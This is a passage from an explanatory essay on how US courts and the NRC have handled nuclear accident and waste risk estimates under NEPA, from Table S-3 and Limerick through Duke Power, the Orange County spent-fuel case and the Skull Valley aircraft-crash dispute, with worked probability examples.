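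*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) strengthened deference under NEPA. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board's environmental study for its limited analysis of the additional drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, told courts to give agencies substantial deference on how far and how deeply to study environmental effects, and quoted *Baltimore Gas* that courts should be "most deferential" to predictive and scientific judgments. He added that a flaw in an environmental study does not always justify setting the project aside. Three justices agreed only with the result, on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully reject the railroad over what other companies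 did with the oil.

The decision makes it even harder for objectors to challenge accident estimates. The NRC can now argue that the depth of its accident study, as well as the resulting figure, is a matter for its judgment. The narrower ground would not help the agency much, because it plainly has the power to refuse a license over a plant's own accident risk.

The law on waste is less settled. The majority in *Seven County* held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. A federal repository would open decades after a reactor and perhaps a thousand miles away. But in 1978 the Supreme Court treated waste as an effect of running the reactor itself, and Bickwit considered it reasonably well settled by 1982 that the NRC could not put off considering waste until someone applied to license a repository. The NRC's 2026 proposal to exclude environmental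 effects that are remote in time or place could bring these two lines of authority into conflict.

Decisions since *Loper Bright* show the same division between law and prediction. In August 2024, in *Beyond Nuclear v. NRC*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's refusal to hold a hearing on objections to a proposed storage facility for spent fuel in New Mexico, finding that the NRC had reasonably rejected the factual claims. *NRC v. Texas*, decided in June 2025, concerned a similar facility in Texas and the purely legal question of whether the NRC may license private storage away from a reactor. The six-justice majority did not decide that question because the challengers had never become parties to the licensing proceeding, but it remarked that history and precedent gave the agency's view significant support. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues would have held the license unlawful. They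 disagreed with the NRC about what Congress had authorized, which they could decide without estimating how likely the stored fuel was to leak.

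## The case for making agencies weigh unlikely harms: severe-accident rulings

Judges who doubt an agency's risk estimate can require that the agency's uncertainty, and the harm that would follow if the estimate proved wrong, have a real chance of changing the decision. The agency, not the court, still judges how likely an accident is, and it may still license the reactor. But it may not acknowledge a serious risk and then set up its procedures so that nobody who can refuse a license weighs that risk.

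Judge David Bazelon set out this view most fully in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), which ruled against Table S-3. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling the following year in an opinion by Justice O'Connor. The reversal upheld the waste table but left open what an agency must do about reactor accidents, where similar reasoning later had more success.

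### Two readings of the zero

Bazelon began with the idea that risk is itself an environmental cost, whether it comes from chance events or from ignorance about how a technology will perform. An ignorant agency must disclose what it knows and what it does not know, but it need not do more. He then considered two things the NRC could have meant by entering zero for waste sealed in a repository.

The zero might have been a finding of fact that buried waste would not escape. Bazelon held that an agency may make such a finding only if there is no significant risk of the harm. If a harm only had to be unlikely, an agency could avoid discussing any uncertain danger by predicting that it would not happen. The evidence did not support a finding that met this standard. Scientists from the US Geological Survey had testified about technical unknowns. A federal review group had told the president in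 1979 that nobody could assure zero release, and that the institutional problems might be harder to solve than the technical ones. The Commission itself had conceded doubts about finding a site and about how the site would perform. Bazelon concluded that the zero, as a finding of fact, was a "self-evident error in judgment".

An invented example shows why "unlikely" is not enough. Suppose burial has a 90 percent chance of working perfectly and a 10 percent chance of failing at a cost of 200 units. The most likely cost is zero, but the average cost is

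0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 20 units.

When the NRC based the table on the outcome that "the probabilities favor", it recorded the most likely cost and left out the average.

Bazelon thought the NRC had more probably meant the zero to keep the waste question with the Commission and away from the licensing boards. He did not object to that in principle. An agency may calculate a cost common to all plants and have every board use the figure. It may also set common costs against common benefits and give the boards only the net value, or even tell them to treat both as zero if it has found that they balance. In each case, someone weighs the cost before the agency issues a license.

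In his view the NRC had not done this. Because of the zero value, the boards did not weigh two risks: that a repository would leak, and that nobody would build one, which would leave the waste somewhere less secure. The Commission had not ruled that these risks were insignificant or that some benefit common to all plants outweighed them. It had considered them "alone, in a vacuum" and then excluded them from the only balancing that took place. Publishing the uncertainties did not correct this, because disclosure under NEPA is supposed to show that the agency has taken a risk into account.

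The Supreme Court disagreed on this point. O'Connor treated the rule as the Commission's judgment that the uncertainty was too small to change any licensing decision. Bazelon had found no such judgment in the record, and some evidence supported him. The NRC recognized that doubts about waste were a relevant cost, particularly for a plant whose costs and benefits were close. Its Appeal Board, which then reviewed the licensing boards' decisions, had strongly implied that the meaning of the waste entry could change the outcome of particular cases.

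Bazelon did approve of the NRC's worst-case figures for radioactive gases. If a plant is worth building even with the greatest harm anyone can reasonably foresee, it is worth building with any lesser harm, so nobody has to settle the true figure. An estimate of zero gives no such assurance. The worst-case approach is the most practical part of the opinion because it lets an agency act under deep uncertainty without claiming to be precise. It works less well for catastrophes, because the upper bound for a reactor accident near a city may be so high that no plant could pass, and the agency would then have to consider probability again.

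### The other two opinions

Judge George Edwards, visiting from the Sixth Circuit, joined Bazelon on everything except cost. New York had argued that the disposal methods assumed in the table were too expensive to be realistic. Bazelon accepted the NRC's finding that these methods would add less than 10 percent to a reactor's capital costs and less than 5 percent to its operating costs, and he expected the government to help if the industry could not pay. Edwards objected that the estimate left out the cost of guarding the waste for 10,000 to 250,000 years. He thought only Congress could commit the public to such an open-ended subsidy.

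Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed with Bazelon about cost but dissented from the rest, writing that the majority had taken "too hard a look". He argued that every figure in the table depended on unprovable assumptions, so an agency required to eliminate uncertainty could never have produced the table. He thought judges should scrutinize a prediction closely if the agency presents it as hard fact and hides the assumptions, but defer as they would to a policy choice if the agency presents it as a judgment and discloses them. He thought the NRC should win because it had been candid.

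Wilkey's test has the merit of rewarding honesty, but an agency could pass it just by admitting its doubts, without letting them affect any license.

In *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review as Translation of Agency Science* (2011), the law professor Emily Hammond Meazell criticized courts for deferring more to an agency because its decision involves science. She argued that they had turned the "frontiers of science" sentence in *Baltimore Gas* into a separate and weaker form of review. She thought this undercut the purposes of review, which include making agencies deliberate and letting outsiders understand their decisions. It also gives an agency a reason to present a policy choice as a technical one. Meazell wanted judges to act more like translators, working through the technical record far enough to explain the agency's reasoning in ordinary language.

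A judge can restate an agency's technical claim in plain language without recalculating anything. That is enough to expose the flaw Bazelon saw in Table S-3, since anyone can understand the difference between "probably zero" and "zero" without knowing geology. It helps less when the dispute is about whether a pump fails once in 1,000 demands or once in 10,000, because a judge can restate both positions accurately and still not know which is right.

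### Accidents too unlikely to study

Even judges who want agencies to weigh unlikely harms accept that some are too unlikely to matter. NEPA does not require an agency to weigh a risk that it successfully classifies as "remote and speculative". The Appeal Board used this idea in 1972 to keep waste out of Vermont Yankee's licensing review, and the AEC built it into a numbered scale for reactor accidents.

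Rules that the AEC proposed in 1971 sorted accidents into nine classes for environmental review. The first eight covered design-basis accidents, and the review had to consider all but the trivial ones in Class One. Class Nine covered severe accidents, which the AEC assumed were so improbable that a plant's environmental statement did not have to discuss their likelihood or consequences. The AEC never adopted the rules in final form, but it and the NRC followed them throughout the 1970s.

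The D.C. Circuit upheld this practice in January 1975 in *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States*, a challenge to Duke Power's McGuire plant near Charlotte, North Carolina. The court reasoned that an event's probability may be "so low as to render it almost totally unworthy of consideration". It added that recognizing a low probability was not the same as ignoring the consequences. In practice, though, once an accident was assigned to Class Nine, nobody had to estimate how many people it would harm. The court ruled months before the NRC published the final *Reactor Safety Study*, so it relied on engineers' judgment that such accidents were very rare, without a completed PRA to support that judgment.

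A cutoff based on probability alone can exclude the greater risk. An accident with a 1 in 1 million chance a year that would kill 50,000 people has an expected toll of 0.05 deaths a year. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that would kill one person has an expected toll of 0.001 deaths a year. A cutoff set between those two probabilities would exclude the first accident, even though its expected toll is 50 times larger.

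The result also depends on how finely analysts divide up the accidents. If a plant has 200 severe accident sequences, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million a year, each one looks remote. Together they have a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the NRC's benchmark for core damage. A PRA adds the sequences up, so it can expose a total risk that an agency would miss by dismissing them one at a time.

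The *Reactor Safety Study* and then Three Mile Island made the exclusion hard to defend, and in June 1980 the NRC withdrew the scale. Its new policy required future environmental statements to give reasoned consideration to severe accidents at the particular plant, including those with external causes. The staff also had to estimate the social and economic effects of emergency measures.

The change did not help opponents of Diablo Canyon, a California coastal plant whose environmental statement was already finished. They asked for a supplement on severe accidents after the discovery of a nearby earthquake fault and the accident at Three Mile Island. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (1984), a D.C. Circuit panel rejected the request, holding that the 1980 policy did not apply retroactively. It also read the policy to mean that the NRC would still consider Class Nine accidents highly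 improbable until research showed otherwise. The full court later reheard the case on other grounds and ruled on the earthquake issue in 1986.

The panel discounted Three Mile Island because the accident released little radiation and so, it reasoned, did not show that accidents with serious environmental effects were likely. Most of the danger does depend on whether the containment holds, but a large release normally begins with core damage. If, for example, the accident led engineers to raise their estimate of core damage from once in 20,000 reactor-years to once in 2,000, and the containment fails in 1 such accident out of 10, the estimate for a large release would rise from once in 200,000 reactor-years to once in 20,000. Three Mile Island was therefore relevant evidence about large releases, though one event could not show how far to revise the estimate.

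### Limerick's accident study and what it left out

Five years later another appeals court, the Third Circuit, took a different view of severe accidents in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, in an opinion by Becker (1989). Limerick Ecology Action, a citizens' group, had challenged the operating license for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, which had one reactor running and another under construction. The plant stood 25 miles from Philadelphia, and the NRC expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of it by 2000.

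The Philadelphia Electric Company's PRA for Limerick covered fires and earthquakes as well as failures inside the plant, and the company changed the design during construction in response to the findings. In its 1984 environmental statement, the NRC's staff reported the results and concluded that accidents at Limerick would add only a small fraction to the risks people already faced. The staff also found that the plant's risks were within the range of those at other plants. It therefore saw nothing special about the site that would justify considering alternatives.

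The citizens' group wanted the NRC to consider severe accident mitigation design alternatives, which are design changes that would limit the harm from a severe accident after it began. The main candidate was a filtered vent. When a core melts, gas and steam can build up until the containment fails. The vent releases the pressure through a filter that traps radioactive solids. Pennsylvania, which supported the group, told the court that France, Sweden and West Germany already used such systems. Another option was a structure to catch a molten core and keep it from breaking through the containment.

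The NRC had sponsored research on these devices, including preliminary work on Limerick. A 1983 report from that research concluded that the agency still needed to seriously examine which measures were best. But the Licensing Board rejected the issue because the group had not identified a particular cost-effective device for a particular accident sequence. The Appeal Board thought the NRC's own studies supplied enough detail, but it excluded the issue under a policy the Commission had adopted after the Licensing Board ruled.

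That policy was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985). The Commission concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and that individual licensing hearings should not consider further measures against severe accidents. Its stated purposes included avoiding unnecessary delay to plants under construction and closing out these issues "for now". Yet it also reported its staff's judgment that severe accidents were the main risk to the public from accidental releases. The agency's environmental statements during the 1970s had therefore left out the accidents that posed the main risk.

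Commissioner James Asselstine dissented from the policy and dissented again when the Commission declined to review the Limerick decision. He cited the NRC's estimate of a 50-50 chance that an accident at least as severe as Three Mile Island would happen within 20 years. About 100 reactors running for 20 years would total 2,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies a rate of about one such accident per 2,900 reactor-years, or three and a half times the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Even at the benchmark rate, the chance of at least one accident over 20 years would be about 18 percent.

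### How the court distinguished *Baltimore Gas*

The NRC's broadest defense was that its safety finding under the Atomic Energy Act made further study under NEPA unnecessary. Becker rejected this because Congress had told agencies to follow NEPA "to the fullest extent possible", and nothing in the Atomic Energy Act excused the NRC from doing so. A plant that is safe enough to license can still have a cheap improvement that the agency ought to consider.

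The agency also relied on *Baltimore Gas*. The zero-release assumption in that case, however, was a formal rule that the NRC had adopted after long proceedings, whereas the 1985 document was a policy statement. An agency that applies a policy statement in a particular case has to defend the policy as if the statement did not exist. The NRC's Appeal Board had treated the 1985 policy as ending the matter, while the NRC's lawyers told the court that it was not binding and that anyone could have challenged it. Becker held that the agency could not take both positions.

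The NRC had also considered accident mitigation less thoroughly than waste. In the 1985 policy, it reached no conclusion about the cost or effectiveness of any design change, and did not find that plants were already too safe for any change to be worthwhile. The court therefore had no expert judgment on the question to defer to.

Finally, severe accidents were poorly suited to a single answer for all plants. Waste from every reactor would go to a common repository, and Becker thought waste would be comparable to severe accidents only if each plant had to store its own forever. The value of a filtered vent depends on the plant's design, construction and location. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had itself written in 1985 that severe accidents were more likely at some plants than at others, and that each plant-specific PRA had exposed relatively unusual weaknesses.

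Some of these grounds are easier for an agency to get around than others. The NRC could fix the defect in its policy statement by adopting the same exclusion as a rule. Supplying the missing evidence or overcoming the differences among plants would be harder. This matters for the agency's 2026 proposal to exclude remote environmental effects. A rule would avoid the procedural problem in *Limerick*, and *Seven County* would help the agency defend the scope of its studies, but an objector could still argue that the NRC had never examined how the excluded accidents vary from plant to plant.

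### Equal probabilities and unequal risks

Becker's argument about location followed from the NRC's own definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Even if every plant had the same design and the same chance of an accident, he reasoned, the risk would vary greatly with the number of people nearby. It would be higher at Limerick than at a plant far from any large city.

Suppose two identical reactors, one at a remote site and one near a city, would each have a large release on average once in 100,000 years. The release would kill 200 people at the remote site and 4,000 near the city, which averages out to 0.002 and 0.04 deaths a year. Over 40 years, a $5 million filter that prevented nine-tenths of those deaths would save an average of 0.072 lives at the remote site and 1.44 near the city. The filter would cost about $69 million per life saved at the remote site and $3.5 million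 near the city. An agency could reasonably require it near the city and reject it at the remote site, even though the accident is equally likely at both.

The staff's finding that Limerick's risks resembled those of other plants did not establish whether a modest expense would reduce those risks substantially. The staff had not compared costs with risk reduction in its environmental statement.

### A finding the NRC never made

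In court, the NRC's lawyers also argued that severe accidents were remote and speculative, so the agency had no duty to consider ways of mitigating them. Becker accepted the legal principle but refused to apply it, because neither the Appeal Board nor the Commission had decided the case on that basis. Since the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decisions of the 1940s, courts have judged an agency's action on the reasons the agency gave at the time, not on reasons its lawyers supply later. The staff had called the likelihood of a severe accident small and comparable to that at other reactors, but had not found it too remote to consider.

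Becker used the "frontiers of science" sentence in *Baltimore Gas* against the NRC, which might have expected it to help. He reasoned that if the likelihood of a severe accident is a matter for experts, judges should be especially reluctant to make a finding that the experts have not made. Refusing to make that finding was therefore a form of deference, even though the agency lost.

He also doubted that the NRC could credibly have made such a finding after Three Mile Island. The agency had spent $50 million on research into severe accidents and had based its emergency rules on the assumption that a serious accident might occur. The company had spent tens of millions of dollars at Limerick to improve safety in such an accident. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since people sensibly insure against events they consider very unlikely. The spending does show that the NRC thought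 the combination of probability and harm was large enough to justify effort, which is close to the test under NEPA.

Becker was not persuaded by the 1984 Diablo Canyon ruling. That panel had inferred from the NRC's continuing research that the agency still considered severe accidents highly improbable, but he thought such extensive research suggested the opposite. The NRC had also prepared Limerick's environmental statement after the 1980 policy took effect, so the duty to discuss severe accidents depended partly on when the agency completed a plant's statement.

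Judge Anthony Scirica, who disagreed with Becker only about sabotage, pointed out that courts had used "remote and speculative" to describe both very improbable events and inquiries with no natural limit. In one example of the latter, an objector asked an agency to study every form of energy conservation as an alternative to a reactor. An inquiry into reactor accidents does have a limit, because a PRA sets out a definite list of sequences to examine. Scirica also thought that a risk had to be both remote and speculative before an agency could ignore it, so an agency could not skip a substantial risk merely because it was hard to measure.

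Federal guidance moved in a similar direction for a time. The White House Council on Environmental Quality required agencies that acted without important information to include a "worst case analysis", and McChesney considered a meltdown one of the best examples of a subject that needed one. The NRC, as an independent agency, declined to adopt the requirement, and the Third Circuit held that it did not have to. In 1986 the council replaced the requirement with a duty to discuss catastrophic effects even if their probability was low, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. That was a sensible middle course between ignoring a meltdown and studying every imaginable disaster. The council rescinded its NEPA regulations in 2025.

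### Where the Third Circuit deferred

The same panel let the NRC leave out other consequences. The environmental statement counted industrial and economic losses for only one year after an accident, because later losses would depend on how well the cleanup went. Becker called a year "surprisingly short", since people planning a hotel or a convention center look further ahead. The NRC had also recognized that contaminated land might stay closed for more than 30 years. Becker still upheld the cutoff because the staff had modeled the first year in detail, used cautious assumptions and explained why they stopped there. The panel also rejected the group's claim about sabotage, with Scirica dissenting.

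The ruling on economic losses is hard to reconcile with the reasoning about design changes. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion in the first year and $500 million in each of the next 29. The one-year figure captures about 6 percent of the $15.5 billion total. The later losses are uncertain, but counting them as zero is plainly a worse estimate than any reasonable range. Edwards had made a similar complaint in 1982 about the cost of guarding waste. An agency can leave out most of an accident's consequences and still satisfy a court that it has considered them, if it explains the cutoff.

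### What the remand changed

The Third Circuit sent the question of design changes back to the NRC in February 1989, and the staff answered it six months later in a supplement to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Environmental Statement related to the operation of Limerick Generating Station* (1989). The staff estimated how much each change would reduce the public's radiation dose from accidents and compared that with its cost. A change passed the initial screening if it cost no more than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. (A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, which adds up the doses to everyone exposed.)

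Seven options passed. Limerick already had two of them, a vent without a filter and an additional way of getting water into the reactor at low pressure. The staff declined to recommend the other five. The company's updated PRA put core damage frequency and public dose at about a quarter of the staff's estimates. The staff had not verified the company's figures, but it was convinced that recent improvements had made the plant safer than the staff had estimated. It also cited doubts about the options' costs and effectiveness, and said some would have operational disadvantages. It found no clear basis for requiring further changes and left the subject to its wider program on severe accidents.

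A fourfold difference in estimated risk can easily decide a comparison like this. A change that costs $2 million and avoids 4,000 person-rem costs $500 per person-rem and passes. If the true risk is a quarter as large, the same change avoids 1,000 person-rem, costs $2,000 per person-rem and fails. The NRC thus rejected measures that had passed its own test partly because of an unchecked calculation by the company that would have to pay for them. *Limerick* required the agency to consider the alternatives, which it had now done, but did not require anyone to test whether the company's lower estimate was right.

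The decision had a larger effect on the NRC's procedures than on the plant. In 1996 the agency required operators seeking to renew a license to analyze ways to mitigate severe accidents, unless the agency had already considered them for that plant. Limerick qualified for the exception because of the 1989 supplement, which the agency had completed in six months under a court order. When the company applied to run the reactors for another 20 years, the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the old analysis was out of date. The NRC refused to reopen the matter, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2016, leaving the plant exempt from a new analysis.

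### Residual risk in Germany

In 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the country's atomic energy law could allow a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The court held that the state's duty to protect life and health obliged licensing authorities to require the precautions that current science showed to be necessary. If engineers could not yet provide them, the authorities had to refuse the license. Beyond those precautions lay a "residual risk" of harm that practical reason could all but exclude. Citizens had to accept this risk as part of living in a technological society, because demanding absolute safety would rule out almost any technology that needs the state's permission. Residual risk resembles the American category of remote and speculative harm, but it is what remains after the authorities have required the necessary precautions, whereas the AEC used the Class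 Nine label to avoid discussing severe accidents in the first place. The German court set a stricter standard but left the technical assessment mainly to the executive rather than to judges.

### The objection of endless hearings

Judges who favor deference worry that a duty to weigh unlikely harms has no stopping point. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NRC* (1982) summarized Wilkey's defense of the zero as a way to spare licensing boards "repeated, endless inquiries into speculative environmental issues". A PRA can make the problem worse because it gives opponents a long list of accident sequences to dispute. The Limerick hearings took 95 days and produced a 20,000-page transcript even though the board excluded severe accident alternatives. Delay also does the harm that Breyer identified if a dirtier plant runs in the reactor's place.

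Bazelon answered that an agency can deal with a common risk once, by rule, provided the result counts in each licensing decision. The agency may also use a cautious upper estimate to avoid arguing about the exact figure. An objector cannot get a hearing merely by speculating about a disaster. In *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court put the initial burden on the objector to show that a neglected alternative deserves the agency's attention, and the NRC's rules require a specific contention with some support. An agency can also end the inquiry by finding that a risk is remote and explaining why. The NRC lost *Limerick* partly because it had not done this.

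With these limits, the hearings would not be endless, but they might still achieve little. The improvements that made Limerick safer came from the company's PRA and from safety work that the industry and the NRC had already begun. The supplement added none, partly because it came so late. By August 1989 one reactor was running and the other was about to receive its full-power license, so any new equipment would have had to fit into a finished plant. The comparison of costs and benefits would have been more useful before construction began in 1974, when the AEC still classed a core melt as too unlikely to discuss.

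## The case for testing the numbers in court or at a hearing

After *Limerick*, the NRC's staff turned down new safety equipment partly because of a risk estimate that the plant's owner had made and nobody else had checked. When experts disagree by a factor of four or a hundred about how likely an accident is, some judges and critics want someone who produced none of the estimates to hear the evidence and decide which calculation is sound. That could be a judge, a licensing board or a panel of outside scientists.

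The main argument for testing the numbers at a hearing is that questioning exposes weak assumptions. A PRA contains thousands of assumptions, and the people who chose them have little reason to point out the doubtful ones, but an opposing expert does. At a hearing, the author of the estimate has to defend those assumptions on the spot.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 case about lead in gasoline, two D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about whether judges should review the science themselves. Bazelon, who later wrote the 1982 ruling against Table S-3, distrusted scientific review by "technically illiterate judges" and preferred to require good procedures. Harold Leventhal answered that Congress had assigned judges to review technical decisions, and that they had to learn enough of the science to do it. That year, a presidential task force under the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science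 court", in which scientists from neighboring fields would hear both sides of a dispute and publish findings of fact. The government never set up a permanent one.

### Four days of evidence in Charlotte

The main American example of a court hearing experts on reactor risk came from a dispute about compensation. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the total that victims of one reactor accident could recover, and by the 1970s the cap was $560 million. The Carolina Environmental Study Group sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional, along with a labor union and 40 people who lived near McGuire and Catawba, two plants that Duke Power was building. They argued that nobody would have built the plants without the cap, so the Act exposed them to a danger and then denied them full compensation for a severe accident.

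The group had already lost the 1975 case over McGuire's license, which the D.C. Circuit decided on the AEC's record alone. According to the opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), some experts had declined to quantify the probability of a major accident, while others had estimated it at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per year for each large reactor.

A constitutional challenge to a statute starts in a district court, where a judge can take testimony. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), Judge James McMillan of the federal court in Charlotte heard four days of evidence in September and October 1976 and toured the unfinished McGuire plant. The hearing was officially only about whether the plaintiffs had standing and whether they had sued too early. But both questions depended partly on whether the danger was real,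 and most of the evidence concerned the likelihood and consequences of a major accident.

### The rival odds

The NRC relied on WASH-1400, which estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, within a factor of five either way. The study put the chance of its worst accident, which would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and $14 billion in property damage, at 1 in a billion. The defendants' witnesses suggested that the risk of a major accident was small enough to disregard in practice.

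Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified for the plaintiffs. He began with what the study implied for Duke's four new reactors, which would run for 40 years each, or 160 reactor-years in all. At the study's own rate, the expected number of core melts is

160 × 1/20,000 = 0.008,

which means a chance of slightly under 1 percent that any of the four would melt. Kendall said the chance might be as high as 4 percent, which is the result at the top of the study's error range. He then argued that the study was too hopeful by a factor of about ten, and put the chance that a single reactor would melt during its 40 years at between 1 and 10 percent. The study's central figure for one reactor over that time is 0.2 percent.

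Kendall also testified that, taking the study at face value, the four reactors had a 2 percent chance of an accident with major consequences. That is hard to reconcile with the study's central estimate, which is only 0.8 percent for a core melt of any kind. Judge McMillan's opinion reports the 2 percent figure without comment and only as testimony, but *Accidents and Bookies* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977) treated it as one of his findings.

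The plaintiffs' criticisms of the study's method were stronger. Kendall and Robert Pollard, who had recently resigned from the NRC, pointed out that the study claimed to cover only the first five years of a reactor's life. They also testified that some of the emergency cooling systems shared water ducts and had controls placed close together, so one event could disable several systems. Saul Levine, testifying for the NRC, conceded that the analysts had found about 130,000 possible accident sequences and narrowed them to the ten they considered most likely. The plaintiffs also put in evidence a review by the Environmental Protection Agency, which had concluded that the study understated the risk by a factor of between one and several hundred.

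Neither side could settle the matter from operating experience. Power reactors worldwide had run for more than 300 reactor-years without a core melt, but the chance of such a record was about 98.5 percent if WASH-1400 was right and still about 86 percent if the true rate was ten times higher, as Kendall thought.

### "Not fanciful but real"

The witnesses' estimates of the probability of a melt that broke open the containment ranged from one in millions to one in a few score. McMillan adopted none of them. "The court is not a bookie," he wrote, and he thought a catastrophe was a real possibility at the odds given by either side. He found as a fact that the probability of an accident costing more than $560 million was "not fanciful but real".

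This was a sensible way to handle the dispute, because a judge who would reach the same result at both ends of the range doesn't have to decide where in the range the truth lies. The method suits a question such as whether the plaintiffs face a genuine threat. It would not have helped the NRC decide whether a filtered vent at Limerick was worth its cost, because that answer changes within the range.

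McMillan's finding about cost was also more moderate than it sounds, and the NRC's own study gave it substantial support. According to Kendall's table of the study's results, an average core melt would cause fewer than one prompt death, about 400 later deaths from cancer and $400 million in property damage. McMillan noted that some recent cases had valued a life at more than $1 million. At $1 million per death, the average melt would cost about $800 million, well over the cap. Most melts might still cost less than the cap, since a few very expensive ones can raise the average.

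He was more willing to judge the study than the odds. He thought it read more like a lawyer's brief than a detached analysis. He noted that nobody responsible had signed it, that only ten of its 140 contributors worked for the NRC, and that a notice inside the cover disclaimed any warranty of its accuracy. These points are weak evidence that the study was wrong. Government contractors routinely print such notices, and a study by the NRC's own employees would not obviously have been more independent.

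McMillan also thought the industry's conduct contradicted its testimony. Companies that called the danger negligible had told Congress in 1956 and again in 1975 that they might not build reactors without a cap on liability. That shows they took the possible loss seriously, but it is weak evidence about the probability of an accident, because a company may refuse even a one-in-a-million chance of bankruptcy.

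He declared the cap unconstitutional in March 1977. He held that it bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness, and placed the cost of a national benefit on whoever happened to live near an accident.

### What the Supreme Court said about the odds

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed McMillan in *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), and no justice would have upheld his ruling. At oral argument, the company's lawyer had called the probability of a large accident "exceedingly small".

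Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, agreed that the plaintiffs could sue, but he relied on harms that were certain. The plants would warm two lakes and release small amounts of radiation in normal operation. He left open whether the possibility of an accident, or the fear of one, would have been enough. Most of the testimony in Charlotte therefore played no part in the ruling on standing, though Burger did rely on McMillan's finding that Duke would probably have been unable to finish and run the plants without the Act.

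In deciding whether the cap was constitutional, Burger treated it as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless Congress acted arbitrarily and irrationally. He thought any ceiling would be arbitrary in some sense, since Congress had to choose it without knowing what an accident would cost. He accepted this one because of the "extremely remote possibility" of an accident whose damages exceeded it and because Congress had promised to take whatever further action was necessary. *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), a comment on the case in the Environmental Law Reporter, highlighted his admission that "the hard truth is that no one can ever know" whether the fund would cover every conceivable accident.

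The two courts' statements about probability are compatible, because a chance of 1 in 20,000 a year is both real and remote. McMillan was deciding whether the danger was large enough for the plaintiffs to complain about, and Burger was deciding whether Congress could reasonably accept it. *Duke Power* still let trial judges hear experts on accident risk, but it made the judges' findings matter much less in a challenge to a statute. The appeals courts that review licenses take no testimony, so parties have since disputed accident estimates mostly before the NRC's own licensing boards.

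### Three estimates for one accident

A licensing board is less independent than a federal judge, because the NRC employs its members and the Commission can overrule them. But the members do not work for the staff who review the application.

The board in the *Orange County* case had three competing calculations of the probability of a single accident. Carolina Power & Light wanted to start using two empty spent-fuel pools at its Shearon Harris plant near Raleigh, North Carolina. Spent fuel has to stay under water for years, and if a pool dries out, the metal tubes that hold the fuel can catch fire. Nearby Orange County argued that the NRC should prepare a full environmental impact statement because a reactor accident could cause a fire in the pools.

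The board broke the county's scenario into seven steps. The core would suffer damage, and the containment would fail or be bypassed. The pools would lose their cooling, radiation would keep workers away, and nobody would be able to restore the cooling or add water. The water would then evaporate, and the fuel would ignite. The board asked the parties for their best estimate of the chance that all seven would happen:

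| Party | Chance per reactor-year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| Carolina Power & Light | 3 in 100 million | 35 million reactor-years |
| NRC staff | 2 in 10 million | 5 million reactor-years |
| Orange County | 1.6 in 100,000 | 60,000 reactor-years |

The county's figure was 80 times the staff's and more than 500 times the company's. Most of the gap came from the later steps. The county's expert, Gordon Thompson, treated them as practically certain once the containment had failed early, because radiation would make the area around the pools inaccessible. The staff and the company estimated each step separately and allowed for the chance that workers would find a way to add water during the days it would take to evaporate.

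In March 2001 the board accepted the staff's estimate and ruled that the accident was remote and speculative, so NEPA did not require an impact statement. The Commission agreed that May. In *Orange County v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2002), a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit denied the county's petitions in a short unpublished judgment. The judges noted that the NRC had compared the three parties' risk calculations. They found no error and relied mainly on the agency's own reasons.

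The case shows the value and limits of testing estimates without a full hearing. Because the board made everyone estimate the same seven steps, an outsider can see exactly where they disagreed. But the board used a special procedure for spent-fuel disputes, in which the parties submit sworn written evidence and argue orally. A full hearing follows only if the board can't otherwise resolve a factual dispute accurately enough. The board never heard the experts cross-examined on whether workers could reach the pools.

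The 2011 Fukushima accident gave each side some support on that point. Explosions and radiation badly hindered efforts to refill the pools, as Thompson would have expected, but the fuel stayed under water. In the pool that caused the most concern, the fuel stayed covered partly by luck, because water had leaked in from the space above the neighboring reactor.

### Fighter jets over Skull Valley

After a full evidentiary hearing, the board rejected Private Fuel Storage's estimate of the probability that an aircraft would crash into its proposed storage site. Private Fuel Storage, a group of utilities, applied in 1997 to keep spent fuel in up to 4,000 steel and concrete casks on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians in Utah. F-16 fighters from Hill Air Force Base flew down the valley thousands of times a year on their way to a training range. In 2001 the Commission decided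 that the site's design did not have to account for a crash if its probability was below one in a million per year. Utah, which opposed the site, argued that a crash was more likely than that.

Both sides started from a standard formula. The yearly chance of a crash into the site is the number of flights, times the crash rate per mile flown, times the area of the target, divided by the width of the corridor in which the planes fly. The board used 7,040 flights, 2.74 crashes per 100 million miles, a target of 0.134 square miles and a corridor 6 miles wide:

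7,040 × 2.74/100,000,000 × 0.134 ÷ 6 = 4.3 in a million.

The company counted fewer flights and spread them over 10 miles, which gave about 2.1 in a million. It then made a much larger reduction for pilot skill, arguing that in 90 percent of crashes the pilot would still control the plane for a time, and that 95 percent of those pilots would steer away from the casks. That would leave 14.5 percent of the crashes, which lowered the company's estimate to about 0.3 in a million.

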